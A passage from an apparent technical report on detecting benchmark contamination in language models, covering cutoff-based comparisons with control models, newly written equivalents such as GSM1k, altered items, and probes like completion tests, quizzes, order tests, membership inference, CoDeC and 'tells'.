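GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet provide the clearest evidence of a jump in commercial models in the LiveCodeBench test described earlier. Its controls could have seen the problems on both sides of each cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* also ran the test on four models with 2024 cutoffs.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
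| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | Excludes zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | Excludes zero |
| GPT-5 mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi K2 | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

The result for GPT-4o is robust. The controls have no significant jump at GPT-4o's cutoff. Using either of two controls alone gives a similar estimate (9.4 or 8.6 points), as does comparing only problems of similar difficulty (8.9 points). The estimate stays between 8.4 and 10.0 points for windows from 100 to 300 days on each side of the cutoff, though it is significant only for windows of 160 days or more. Comparing only problems of similar difficulty reduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump to 7.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

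DeepSeek-V3 has no significant jump at its stated cutoff, but it has significant jumps of 7.9 and 10.3 points at April and May 2024. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* suggests that the model's training data included solutions to contests from that spring without a sharp end date. The programming-contest data may instead have ended a couple of months before the rest. The windows around April and May share most of their problems, so the two jumps are not independent evidence.

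GPT-5's result is a reason for caution about the method, because contamination should not make a model do 12 points worse on older problems. More likely, the control models were relatively better at newer problems for some other reason, so the two gaps would have differed even without contamination. The same kind of mismatch could produce a false +12 points for another model. The jumps for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more convincing because they appear at each model's own cutoff and not at the other's.

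### Audits on forecasting questions

Some audits still compare accuracy before and after the cutoff without a control. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were between 5 and 26 points more accurate on questions resolved before their cutoffs, but these gaps could also come from recency. The paper also ranked the models on all 208 questions and again on 94 clean ones. The two rankings correlated at only 0.53, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. The paper attributes the change to contamination, but with 94 questions, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, which alone could reorder many of the models.

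*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* tested four leading models on ForecastBench questions resolved within 90 days of the models' cutoffs. The controls were MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, both with January 2026 cutoffs. Scores are improvements in Brier score over the crowd, so a positive jump means the model did better relative to the crowd on the older questions. The last column gives the smallest effect the test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

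| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump | 95% interval | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |

None of the four jumps is significant, and the models did not have larger jumps at their own cutoffs than at one another's.

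A second test of GPT-5.5 used a cleaner control, ForecastBench's archived forecasts from GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1. Those models submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, so the forecasts can't contain leakage, whatever the models had trained on. Comparing GPT-5.5's later forecasts with the archived ones gave a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.124.

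The two GPT-5.5 results may differ partly because the controls, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, memorised some of the same outcomes. Their training data runs to January 2026, so it could cover all the questions before December but only about the first two of the three months after. If the controls gained as much from memory as GPT-5.5 did, and the questions were evenly spread, they would have a gap equal to a third of the leakage. Subtracting that gap would shrink a jump of 0.078 to about 0.052. The first test is also noisier, because models from different companies vary more in which questions they find hard. Its interval overlaps with that of the second test, so the results do not contradict each other.

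The larger figure is reasonable evidence of leakage in GPT-5.5, but it depends on just 60 questions from before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it. The interval comes from resampling groups of questions that share a source and a month. Four sources and three months give at most 12 groups before the cutoff, and intervals based on so few groups are often too narrow. The method also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates without a cutoff, including a significant one of 0.030 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

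Other checks support the finding. Adjusting for the trend after the cutoff leaves a jump of 0.074. If the true cutoff is December 1, moving the assumed date 30 days later should reduce the jump to 0.036, and it fell to 0.037. Some archived forecasts for later questions were made closer to the outcome, which could have made the archive unusually good on newer questions. Keeping only forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead raised the jump to 0.108, though only 31 of the older questions remained.

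The paper also used difference-in-differences on five models, with GPT-5 as the control and July 2025 as the dividing line. All five did better on the older questions, by 0.006 to 0.060. Subtracting GPT-5's gap gave estimates from −0.034 to 0.020, none of them significantly positive. Two were significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5's gap was too large a correction for those models.

### What a null result can exclude

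The detectable effects in the table are 2.8 times the standard error (2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used earlier to calculate sample sizes). They range from about 0.05 to 0.11, which is large for this kind of leakage. The contaminated twin was trained on the outcomes of hundreds of questions, up to 64 times each, and its jump was 0.052. None of the four cross-model tests would have had an 80% chance of detecting a jump of that size. The twin's average gain was 0.024, less than half the smallest detectable effect.

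These figures are also averages over all the older questions. If the training data contained only a quarter of the outcomes, an average effect of 0.05 would mean a gain of 0.20 on those questions. Perfect recall can only reduce the error to zero, so a gain that large is possible only if the model's error without recall would have been at least 0.20, roughly that of a forecaster who gives 55% to an event that happens.

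If the control is sound, the test rules out effects larger than the upper end of the interval. For GPT-5.5 in the cross-model test, it rules out jumps above 0.070. For GPT-5.4, it seems to rule out jumps above 0.007, but only because the estimate was −0.051. A negative estimate that large may mean the control is mismatched, so the low limit is not very reassuring.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, make a similar calculation for tests that give each benchmark item a score for how familiar it seems to the model. The smallest share of exposed items that such a test can reliably detect is about

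α = 2.486/(e√m),

where m is the number of items and e is the difference in average score between seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. With 500 items and e = 0.5, the test would usually miss contamination affecting less than about 22% of the benchmark. Estimating e requires examples that the model is known to have seen, as well as clean ones, and outsiders rarely have the first kind for a commercial model. The formula also proved unreliable for small samples. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes in nine experiments, and the actual detection rates missed the target in all nine. They got safer sample sizes by simulating the exact test they planned to run.

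## Comparing old benchmarks with newly written equivalents

Many benchmarks come out all at once, so they have no later items to compare with earlier ones. A tester can instead write new items to the same specification and compare a model's accuracy on the old and new sets. If the new items postdate the model's training data and recency does not matter, as in arithmetic, the expected gap is

expected gap = da + h.

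As before, da is the inflation from exposure to the old items, and h is the number of points by which the old items are easier. The method works only if h is close to zero or the tester can measure it.

### Writing GSM1k

The best-known case is GSM1k, a newly written equivalent of GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues built it at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They spent about $180,000 on human annotators and banned chatbots. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took as many. One of the new problems asks how many weeks someone must work, at $15 an hour and 30 hours a week, to buy a $3,600 car.

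The annotators wrote 2,108 problems. Other annotators solved them without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further audit, 1,375 were left. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, and language models are less accurate with large numbers. The team therefore dropped another 170 problems to match GSM8K's distribution of answer sizes, leaving 1,205.

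Zhang and colleagues then checked the match between GSM1k and GSM8K in three ways. Nineteen people who had not written any problems tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Finally, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

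The last two checks provide limited evidence. The timed test covered only about 60 solved problems from each set, and the difference of 0.29 has a margin of error of roughly 0.8. The largest GPT-2 model solved 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones, and these rates are too low to show which set is harder.

### Which models did worse on the new problems

The table shows some of the roughly 60 models in the study. The main prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, and the alternative prompt used examples from elsewhere. Gaps are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded scores.

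| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
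| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Each gap has a margin of error of about 2 to 4 points, so the pattern across families is more convincing than any single result. Almost every model in Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral's family did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time mostly scored about the same on both sets. A difference in difficulty between the two sets does not easily explain this pattern, because Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B had similar scores on GSM8K, but Phi-2 lost 6.3 points on the new problems and Llama 2 70B lost less than one.

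The size of a gap can depend heavily on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the main prompt and did 3 points better on GSM1k. With the alternative prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and did 6 points worse on GSM1k. The results probably differ because the automatic scorer rejected many correct answers for being in the wrong format.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' small gaps. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They favour the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. High scores also leave little room for a gap. A model that can solve 93% of the problems unaided would gain only 3.5 points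 from remembering half the answers. GPT-4o's result is therefore good evidence that its score was fair, but not that it had never seen GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gaps between models' scores on the old and new problems were linked to memorization. They measured the average log probability per character that each model assigned to GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the text the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models, whose training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned the text a high probability but had almost no gap.

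Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k scores, although it did not assign GSM8K's text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model used in its training may have exposed it to GSM8K's chains of reasoning but not to the problems themselves. Developers can also widen the gap by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on GSM8K. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore treats GSM1k as evidence of exposure-related effects in some model families, but not as a measurement that isolates contamination.

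### How a harder new set imitates contamination

Suppose the new items are slightly harder, enough to lower a clean model's score from 70% to 67%. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Old items | New items | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, known not to have seen the old items | 70% | 67% | 3 |
| Model A, also unexposed | 80% | 77% | 3 |
| Model B, exposed to the old items | 85% | 77% | 8 |

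Without the clean model, a tester would conclude that contamination added 3 points to A's score and 8 to B's. Subtracting the clean model's 3-point gap gives the right answers, 0 and 5. This is the difference-in-differences calculation again, with old and new test sets instead of dates.

A weak control is a problem here too, because a given difference in difficulty affects middling scores most. If the new items reduce every model's odds of success by the same proportion, and one model's score falls from 70% to 67%, then a score of 95% would fall to 94.3% and a score of 1% to 0.9%.

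GSM1k's own results suggest that its problems may have been slightly harder than GSM8K's for weak models, even though people solved them a little faster. Pythia-12B is also clean, since its training data predates GSM8K, yet with the alternative prompt it solved 4.9% of the GSM8K problems and only 3.0% of the GSM1k problems. That drop is larger than chance would usually produce in one model, but some such results are likely among about 60 models.

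Human solvers can calibrate the difficulty, but detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 attempts on each set, by the sample-size formula used earlier. People and models may also find different things hard. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a finer method for a related comparison. Each item gets a difficulty score equal to the share of a panel of clean models that solve it, and the two groups of items are resampled until their scores match.

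### Testing whether two sets match

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) call a test set written after the original benchmark a "retro-holdout", and accept one only if four statistical tests fail to distinguish it from the original. They wrote one for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They could not write one for the whole benchmark, since its creators had selected some questions because a particular version of GPT-3 got them wrong, and that version is no longer available.

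| Test | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of three models older than TruthfulQA | Differences of 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3 points | 0 |
| A trained classifier guesses which set an item is from | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People pick the one new item out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Average similarity in meaning between items | p = 6.7% | p above 5% |

The new set passed all four tests, but the samples were small, so the tests could have missed a difference. The 3.3-point difference in accuracy for the model Davinci-002 had a margin of ±8 points. Old models are also weak, so they may score the same on two benchmarks of different difficulty. Haimes and colleagues compare them to a primary-school pupil who might get the same mark on two mathematics exams, one covering all of school and the other covering the lower years and university. To reduce this problem, they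 made the task easier for the old models, for example by letting them choose several answers.

Haimes and colleagues tested 20 newer models, some of which scored up to 16 points higher on the original questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4, whereas commercial models mostly avoided such gaps on GSM1k. A 3-point mismatch in difficulty would explain only a small part of gaps that size. Haimes and colleagues also conclude that developers will game evaluations without oversight, but a gap cannot show whether a model's exposure to the questions was deliberate.

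They also ran their tests on the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. The classifier distinguished them from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance, and the similarity test gave p = 3.0%. Human judges had missed the difference the classifier detected. A difference in wording may not affect difficulty, but it means the two sets are not interchangeable.

### Correcting for difficulty with many models

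*ConStat*, by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), does not require the sets to be equally hard. It uses about 20 reference models to learn how scores on the new set usually translate into scores on the old one:

1. Run the reference models on both sets.
2. Pair the best score on the new set with the best on the old one, the second best with the second best, and so on, then fit a smooth curve H through the pairs.
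3. Read off the tested model's expected score on the old set, H(new score).
4. Subtract this from its actual score on the old set. The difference is the estimated inflation.
5. Repeat with random resamples of the models and items to get a margin of error.

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the new set and 72% on the old set, which is harder. Reference models that score 60% on the new set would get 37% on the old one, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Comparing the model's two scores directly would give an estimate of 12 points.

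Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated. With new items written by GPT-4 Turbo, the method detected contamination in 98% of the models. Its estimates of score inflation closely matched the true inflation (r² = 0.94), which they measured on the half of each benchmark they had kept out of training.

The method estimates inflation in commercial and open models relative to the reference models, so if the reference models are also contaminated, it measures only the excess. The choice of new items also affects the estimate. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the method estimates an inflation of 8.3 points, with a lower bound of 4.5. GSM1k's simple comparison gave 2.7 points for the same model, with a margin of about 4. The two results are just about compatible, but the first looks like serious contamination, while the second could be due to chance.

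Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as any inflated performance that does not carry over to similar tests, whether or not the model saw the items, so it can include effects unrelated to exposure. When they used a different benchmark, MathQA, as the new set, Phi-2's score on GSM8K appeared to be inflated by 36 points. They suspect that the difference in format caused this, because models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer MathQA's multiple-choice questions immediately.

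### Altered items

Altering old items takes less work than writing new ones. A tester can reword a question, change its numbers or modify the task, and see whether the score falls. Rewording does not always remove the advantage of having memorized the original. In the *ConStat* experiments, tests with reworded benchmarks failed to detect some of the deliberately contaminated models. The undetected models had all trained on reworded items or had seen the benchmark only once.

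Changing the numbers changes the answer, but it can also change the difficulty, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives an example from MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems. The original asks for the range of

y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1).

Suppose the original problem asks for the range of y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1). The numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so the fraction reduces to x + 2 with x = −1 excluded, and y can be anything except 1. MATH-Perturb's "simple" variant has x + 2 in the denominator, and the same method works. If the denominator were x + 3, nothing would cancel, and the solver would have to find the turning points of x + 2/(x + 3). A model could fail that version even if it had never seen the original. *RIDE* (2025) deliberately makes problems harder. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 8 of 30 AIME problems before the changes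 and 3 after, but this drop can't be read as a measure of memorization because the new problems are harder.

A model can also be brittle, meaning that small changes unrelated to the mathematics cause it to make mistakes. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that SDAR-4B-Chat scored 86.1% on GSM8K, 82.6% on GSM1k and 75.9% on GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems by changing numbers or adding irrelevant details. The paper interprets both drops as signs of contamination. But a model that had only lost the benefit of memorization should score about the same on GSM-Plus as on the entirely new problems in GSM1k. SDAR-4B-Chat scored nearly 7 points lower, so the rest of the drop must have another cause, such as the irrelevant details. Memorization could contribute if the model recited the old answer to a changed question, but the drop would still overstate how much memorization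 had inflated the GSM8K score.

The most useful studies of altered items therefore make the same changes to items that the model cannot have seen. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They reworded the bug reports, renamed each project's own files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near each bug. Django's QuerySet class, for example, might become LedgerSuite. They kept a version with altered code only if it still contained the bug and passed the tests that the original passed.

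The changes lowered the success rates of four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 6.0 to 14.4 points, with renaming causing the largest drop. On SWE-rebench tasks newer than the models, the same changes made the agents take more steps but did not lower their success rates. This is good evidence that the changes did not simply make the tasks harder, though SWE-rebench's monthly sets are so small that a 6-point drop could be only a few tasks.

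The result shows less clearly what the models had memorised. A model that knows Django well would lose some of that advantage when the names changed, even if it had never seen the bug or its fix. Models may know SWE-rebench's projects less well, in which case they would have less of an advantage to lose. The drop therefore measures reliance on familiar code in general, which may include the test items.

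*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports similar drops without such a control. On 89 coding tasks with changed requirements or starting code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper attributes this to "benchmaxxing", or training towards a benchmark without using its test items, but the scores could also have fallen because the changed tasks were harder.

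### When the new set becomes public

A newly written set stops being a holdout once models can train on it. Haimes and colleagues guarantee that their new TruthfulQA set is a holdout only for models with cutoffs before January 2024, when parts of it went online. That excludes every model in the earlier table of stated cutoffs.

Zhang and colleagues kept most of GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025. To test commercial models, they had to send the questions to the companies' servers, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. For a model trained on data from after the release, similar scores on GSM8K and GSM1k no longer show that the GSM8K score is fair, because memorization may have raised both.

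Each new set must again be matched to the original benchmark, and this gets harder with time. The writers have to avoid any event or discovery from after the original's release, and clean models of useful ability become scarcer. Haimes and colleagues recommend that creators of new benchmarks instead withhold some items from the start, regularly compare scores on the public and private parts, and retire the benchmark when a significant gap appears. If the creators choose the private items at random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance.

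## Probing a model for memorised test items

A tester can infer contamination by comparing a model's scores on old and new items, or look for memory directly by checking whether the model reproduces or recognises the text of a test item. Some of these probes need only the model's replies, while others need token probabilities, which are rarely available for leading commercial models. Probes don't require newer test items, so they seem well suited to benchmarks whose items were all released at once, but researchers have often calibrated them on newer text.

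### Completing an item

The simplest probe gives the model the first part of an item and checks whether it writes the rest. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) compares two prompts for this. The "guided" prompt names the dataset and the part the item comes from, such as the test set, and asks for the exact continuation. The "general" prompt asks for a continuation without naming the dataset.

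One item in the WNLI dataset describes a dog that chased a cat up a tree and then says "It waited at the top." The model has to write a second sentence that follows from this. GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", exactly as in the dataset, when given the guided prompt, but wrote a longer sentence of its own when given the general prompt.

Golchin and Surdeanu argue that contamination must be the cause if a model's completions are better with the guided prompt, because the prompts differ only in whether they name the dataset. In this example, though, only the guided prompt includes an instruction to produce an exact match, and the right answer is short enough to guess.

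Under the more reliable rule, which doesn't use the general prompt, a test set counts as contaminated if GPT-4, acting as a judge, finds one exact match or two near-exact matches among ten completions. The results matched those of human experts on all 14 sets tested on GPT-4 and 13 of the 14 tested on GPT-3.5. This agreement doesn't show that the rule is equally accurate at detecting contamination, because the experts applied the same rule to the same completions, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what the models had trained on. Better evidence comes from fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, after which it reproduced at least one item from each exactly.

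A model's failure to complete test items is much weaker evidence than a success. If a model can recite 5% of a benchmark, a sample of ten items has only a 40% chance of including one it can recite. A model may also refuse to reproduce text that might be under copyright.

### Picking out the original wording

Recognising a text is easier than reciting it. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave models five options: the original item, three versions in which GPT-4 had replaced some words with synonyms, and an option to choose none of them. One original contains the phrase "investing £35m in opening three new hotels", and one altered version replaces "investing" with "allocating".

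Models tend to favour certain letters, so the researchers first ran a quiz in which every version was altered. On 100 items from the news dataset AG News, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, E (none of them) 71 times, and B, C and D never. They then put the originals at B, C and D in turn, and GPT-4 picked them 88, 80 and 75 times. The highest figure, 88%, is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for chance:

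lower estimate = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀),

where p₁ is the share of originals picked and p₀ is how often the model chose the same letter when no original was present. For Llama 2 on a dataset called RTE, p₁ was 40% and p₀ about 14%, so the lower estimate was 30%.

Golchin and Surdeanu checked the quiz by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets, MeetingBank and AuTexTification. They then gave each model 100-item quizzes in which all, half or none of the items came from the training set. The counts for the mixed quiz can be calculated from the precision and recall they report.

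| Model and dataset | All seen: originals picked | Mixed quiz: seen originals picked | Mixed quiz: unseen originals picked | None seen: originals picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 87 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 3 of 100 |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 70 of 100 | 35 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 5 of 100 |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 85 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 2 of 100 |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 74 of 100 | 37 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2 of 100 |

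The quiz is far more sensitive than completion, which found at most 1% of the items in any of these tests. The quiz's upper estimates for the mixed quiz, 47% to 49%, were close to the true 50% partly because two kinds of error cancelled out. On AuTexTification, for example, GPT-3.5 missed 15 items it had seen and picked 13 it had not. The quiz is therefore better at estimating how much of a dataset a model has seen than at identifying which items.

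On the test or validation sets of seven older datasets, the upper estimates for GPT-4 ranged from 51% to 95%. These estimates are harder to trust because GPT-4 also wrote the altered versions, so it might pick the original only because the wording differs from its own. Golchin and Surdeanu tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on unseen originals, but not GPT-4.

### Testing the published order

A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can look for signs that it has memorised the order of a benchmark's items. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) proposed this test. The title uses "black box" more loosely than this report, where the term means text-only access, which is not enough to run the test.

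Suppose a benchmark's file lists its questions in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the file may find that order more probable than others, but a model that has never seen it has no reason to. In its basic form, the test has three steps:

1. Join the items in their published order and measure the probability the model assigns to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items many times and measure the probability of each version.
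3. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order)/(1 + number of shuffles).

With 99 shuffles, the published order can rank from first to hundredth. For a clean model, it is another random order, so it has a 1% chance of ranking first. A tester who requires p ≤ 0.05 will therefore wrongly flag a clean model as contaminated at most 5% of the time, whatever the model's size or ability. Few other contamination tests provide this guarantee, and this one doesn't require a cutoff date or a clean control.

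The guarantee depends on the order being arbitrary. If a file runs from easy questions to hard ones, or groups questions by topic, a model that wasn't trained on it might also assign a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones. Fu and colleagues warn that the assumption may not hold for coding and reasoning tasks. Benchmark creators can make the order arbitrary by shuffling the file before publishing it.

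A negative result is weak evidence against contamination, because a model can train on the items without seeing them in the order tested. The developer may have shuffled the file, or a web crawler may have collected the questions from separate pages. The AIME solutions in Claude Opus 4.5's training data, for example, could have come from wiki pages with one problem each.

### Why membership inference seemed to work

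Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods are based on the assumption that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. The simplest method measures the model's average loss on the text. Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens, because unseen text should contain more tokens with very low probability. The zlib method compares the model's loss with the text's compressed size under a standard file compressor, to account for some texts being more repetitive than others.

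Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that the method scores a random text from the training data as more familiar than a random text outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

These methods seemed to work when the unseen text was newer than the training text. Early tests often compared Wikipedia articles about events from before the model's training with articles about later events. The model would assign lower probability to the new names and facts in the later articles whether or not it had trained on the older ones. A program that looked only for dates could pass the same test without using the model.

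In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that these attacks did little better than guessing at distinguishing training text from held-out text in the same dataset. They concluded that differences in date between training and held-out text could explain much of the attacks' earlier success.

Fu and colleagues found the same pattern with up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from each dataset. On pre-training data, the average AUC across methods stayed close to 0.5 for both Pythia and OLMo 2. On fine-tuning data, the best method reached an AUC of 0.994 on one medical dataset, but the average across methods on another was only 0.52.

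When the seen and unseen texts came from different subjects, the AUC depended mostly on which subject was more predictable. The method looked excellent if the seen text came from the more predictable subject and worse than guessing if it came from the less predictable one.

Any probe calibrated on post-cutoff text can mistake a model's familiarity with an earlier period for memorisation of test items. Suppose a tester finds that text from 2026 always scores below 0.3 and treats anything above that as seen. A benchmark from 2021 might score 0.4 because the model knows that period's vocabulary and topics well, even if none of the items were in its training data. Testers usually suspect old benchmarks, so this bias tends to produce false accusations. A fair calibration needs unseen text from the same period and of the same kind as the benchmark, and outsiders rarely have any for a commercial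 model.

### How related text changes the model's predictions

A newer approach compares the model with itself. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how well a model predicts an item, then put one or more other items from the same dataset in front of it and measure again. The extra items usually help with an unfamiliar dataset because they show its style and vocabulary. If the model has already learned the dataset, they add little and can interfere with what it remembers. The method, called CoDeC, scores a dataset by

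CoDeC score = share of items that the model predicts less well with the added text.

Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models with known training data and got an AUC of 0.999 for separating whole datasets the models had seen from those they hadn't. However, all the unseen datasets came out after the models' cutoffs, so the test has the same weakness that misled earlier researchers. Their fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that the score responds to exposure. When they trained four models on a dataset, its score rose above 90% each time.

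A high CoDeC score can also come from familiarity with similar material. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model also had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not seen. During OLMo 7B's training, the scores for seen and unseen datasets moved apart within the first 10,000 of 477,000 steps and then stayed fairly stable. The model had processed only about 2% of its training text by then, so the score probably reflects familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular documents. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data.

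CoDeC needs token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea for models that return only text. Added context changes the model's most likely next token at only about 10% of positions, and they call the informative ones "tells". The procedure has five steps:

1. Take about 100 documents from the dataset. For each one, find the three others that share the most words with it, and use 100 tokens from each as context.
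2. Choose up to 16 positions in the document that follow a run of at least two tokens also found in the context. Longer matches take priority.
3. At each position, give the model the true text up to that point and ask for the next token, once with the context and once without.
4. Count the positions where the context turns a wrong prediction into a right one ("helped") and those where it does the opposite ("hurt").
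5. Calculate the score as hurt/(helped + hurt).

For one patent text in Pythia's training data, the context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, a score of 0.85. For a patent text from 2025, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, a score of 0.09. Part of the difference arises because context can hurt only where the model was already right, which happens more often on familiar text. Testing 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests (100 × 16 × 2).

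### Whether "tells" track exposure or dates

Across 11 open models, the mean AUC was 0.952 for separating whole datasets. The three rival text-only methods averaged between 0.56 and 0.73. Nine of the models had trained on the same corpus, the Pile, and Lau and colleagues tested them on much the same datasets, so those nine results are more like repeats of one test than independent successes. The two OLMo models, trained on a different corpus, scored 0.859 and 0.910.

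The unseen datasets, which included recent benchmarks and news and patents from 2025, were again newer than the models' training data. A simple classifier that used only the words, with no language model, reached an AUC of 0.718, so the seen and unseen datasets could be partly distinguished without any evidence of memorisation.

Lau and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They took 14 models trained on the Pile and fine-tuned them on random selections from 16 later datasets, which produced 56 versions. Because the selections were random, a dataset's date and style no longer consistently indicated whether a model had seen it.

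| AUC | "Tells" | CoDeC | Min-K% | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, whole datasets | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.599 | 0.759 |
| Random fine-tuning, whole datasets | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.879 | 0.550 |
| Original models, single documents | 0.780 | 0.856 | 0.580 | 0.771 |

The zlib method fell almost to chance, so its earlier success was probably due largely to differences between the datasets. "Tells" and CoDeC still worked. In a smaller experiment, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410M on GSM8K, on MBPP, on both or on neither. The "tells" score separated the two benchmarks only when the model had trained on just one of them, and it always identified the right one.

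These checks show that the score responds to exposure, but not how often it would wrongly flag an old benchmark that a model never saw in pre-training. Fine-tuning on a few datasets leaves a stronger trace than including them once in a huge pre-training corpus. In the fine-tuning test, counting the model's correct next-token predictions worked better than "tells", with an AUC of up to 0.935.

The method's errors on the original models suggest that it has trouble with closely matched text. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it found 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. Most of the 13 misses were for the Pile's arXiv papers. Six of the nine false alarms were for the 2025 patents, and the Pile contains many older patents. A benchmark that resembles other training material could cause the same kind of false alarm.

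### Results on commercial models

Lau and colleagues also tested five commercial models, for about $133 in total. The method needs prefill, a feature that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue it. Without prefill, a chat model tends to respond to the text instead of continuing it. In a test of the prompt format, wrapping the text in a user's message cut the share of correct next tokens from 74% to under 2%.

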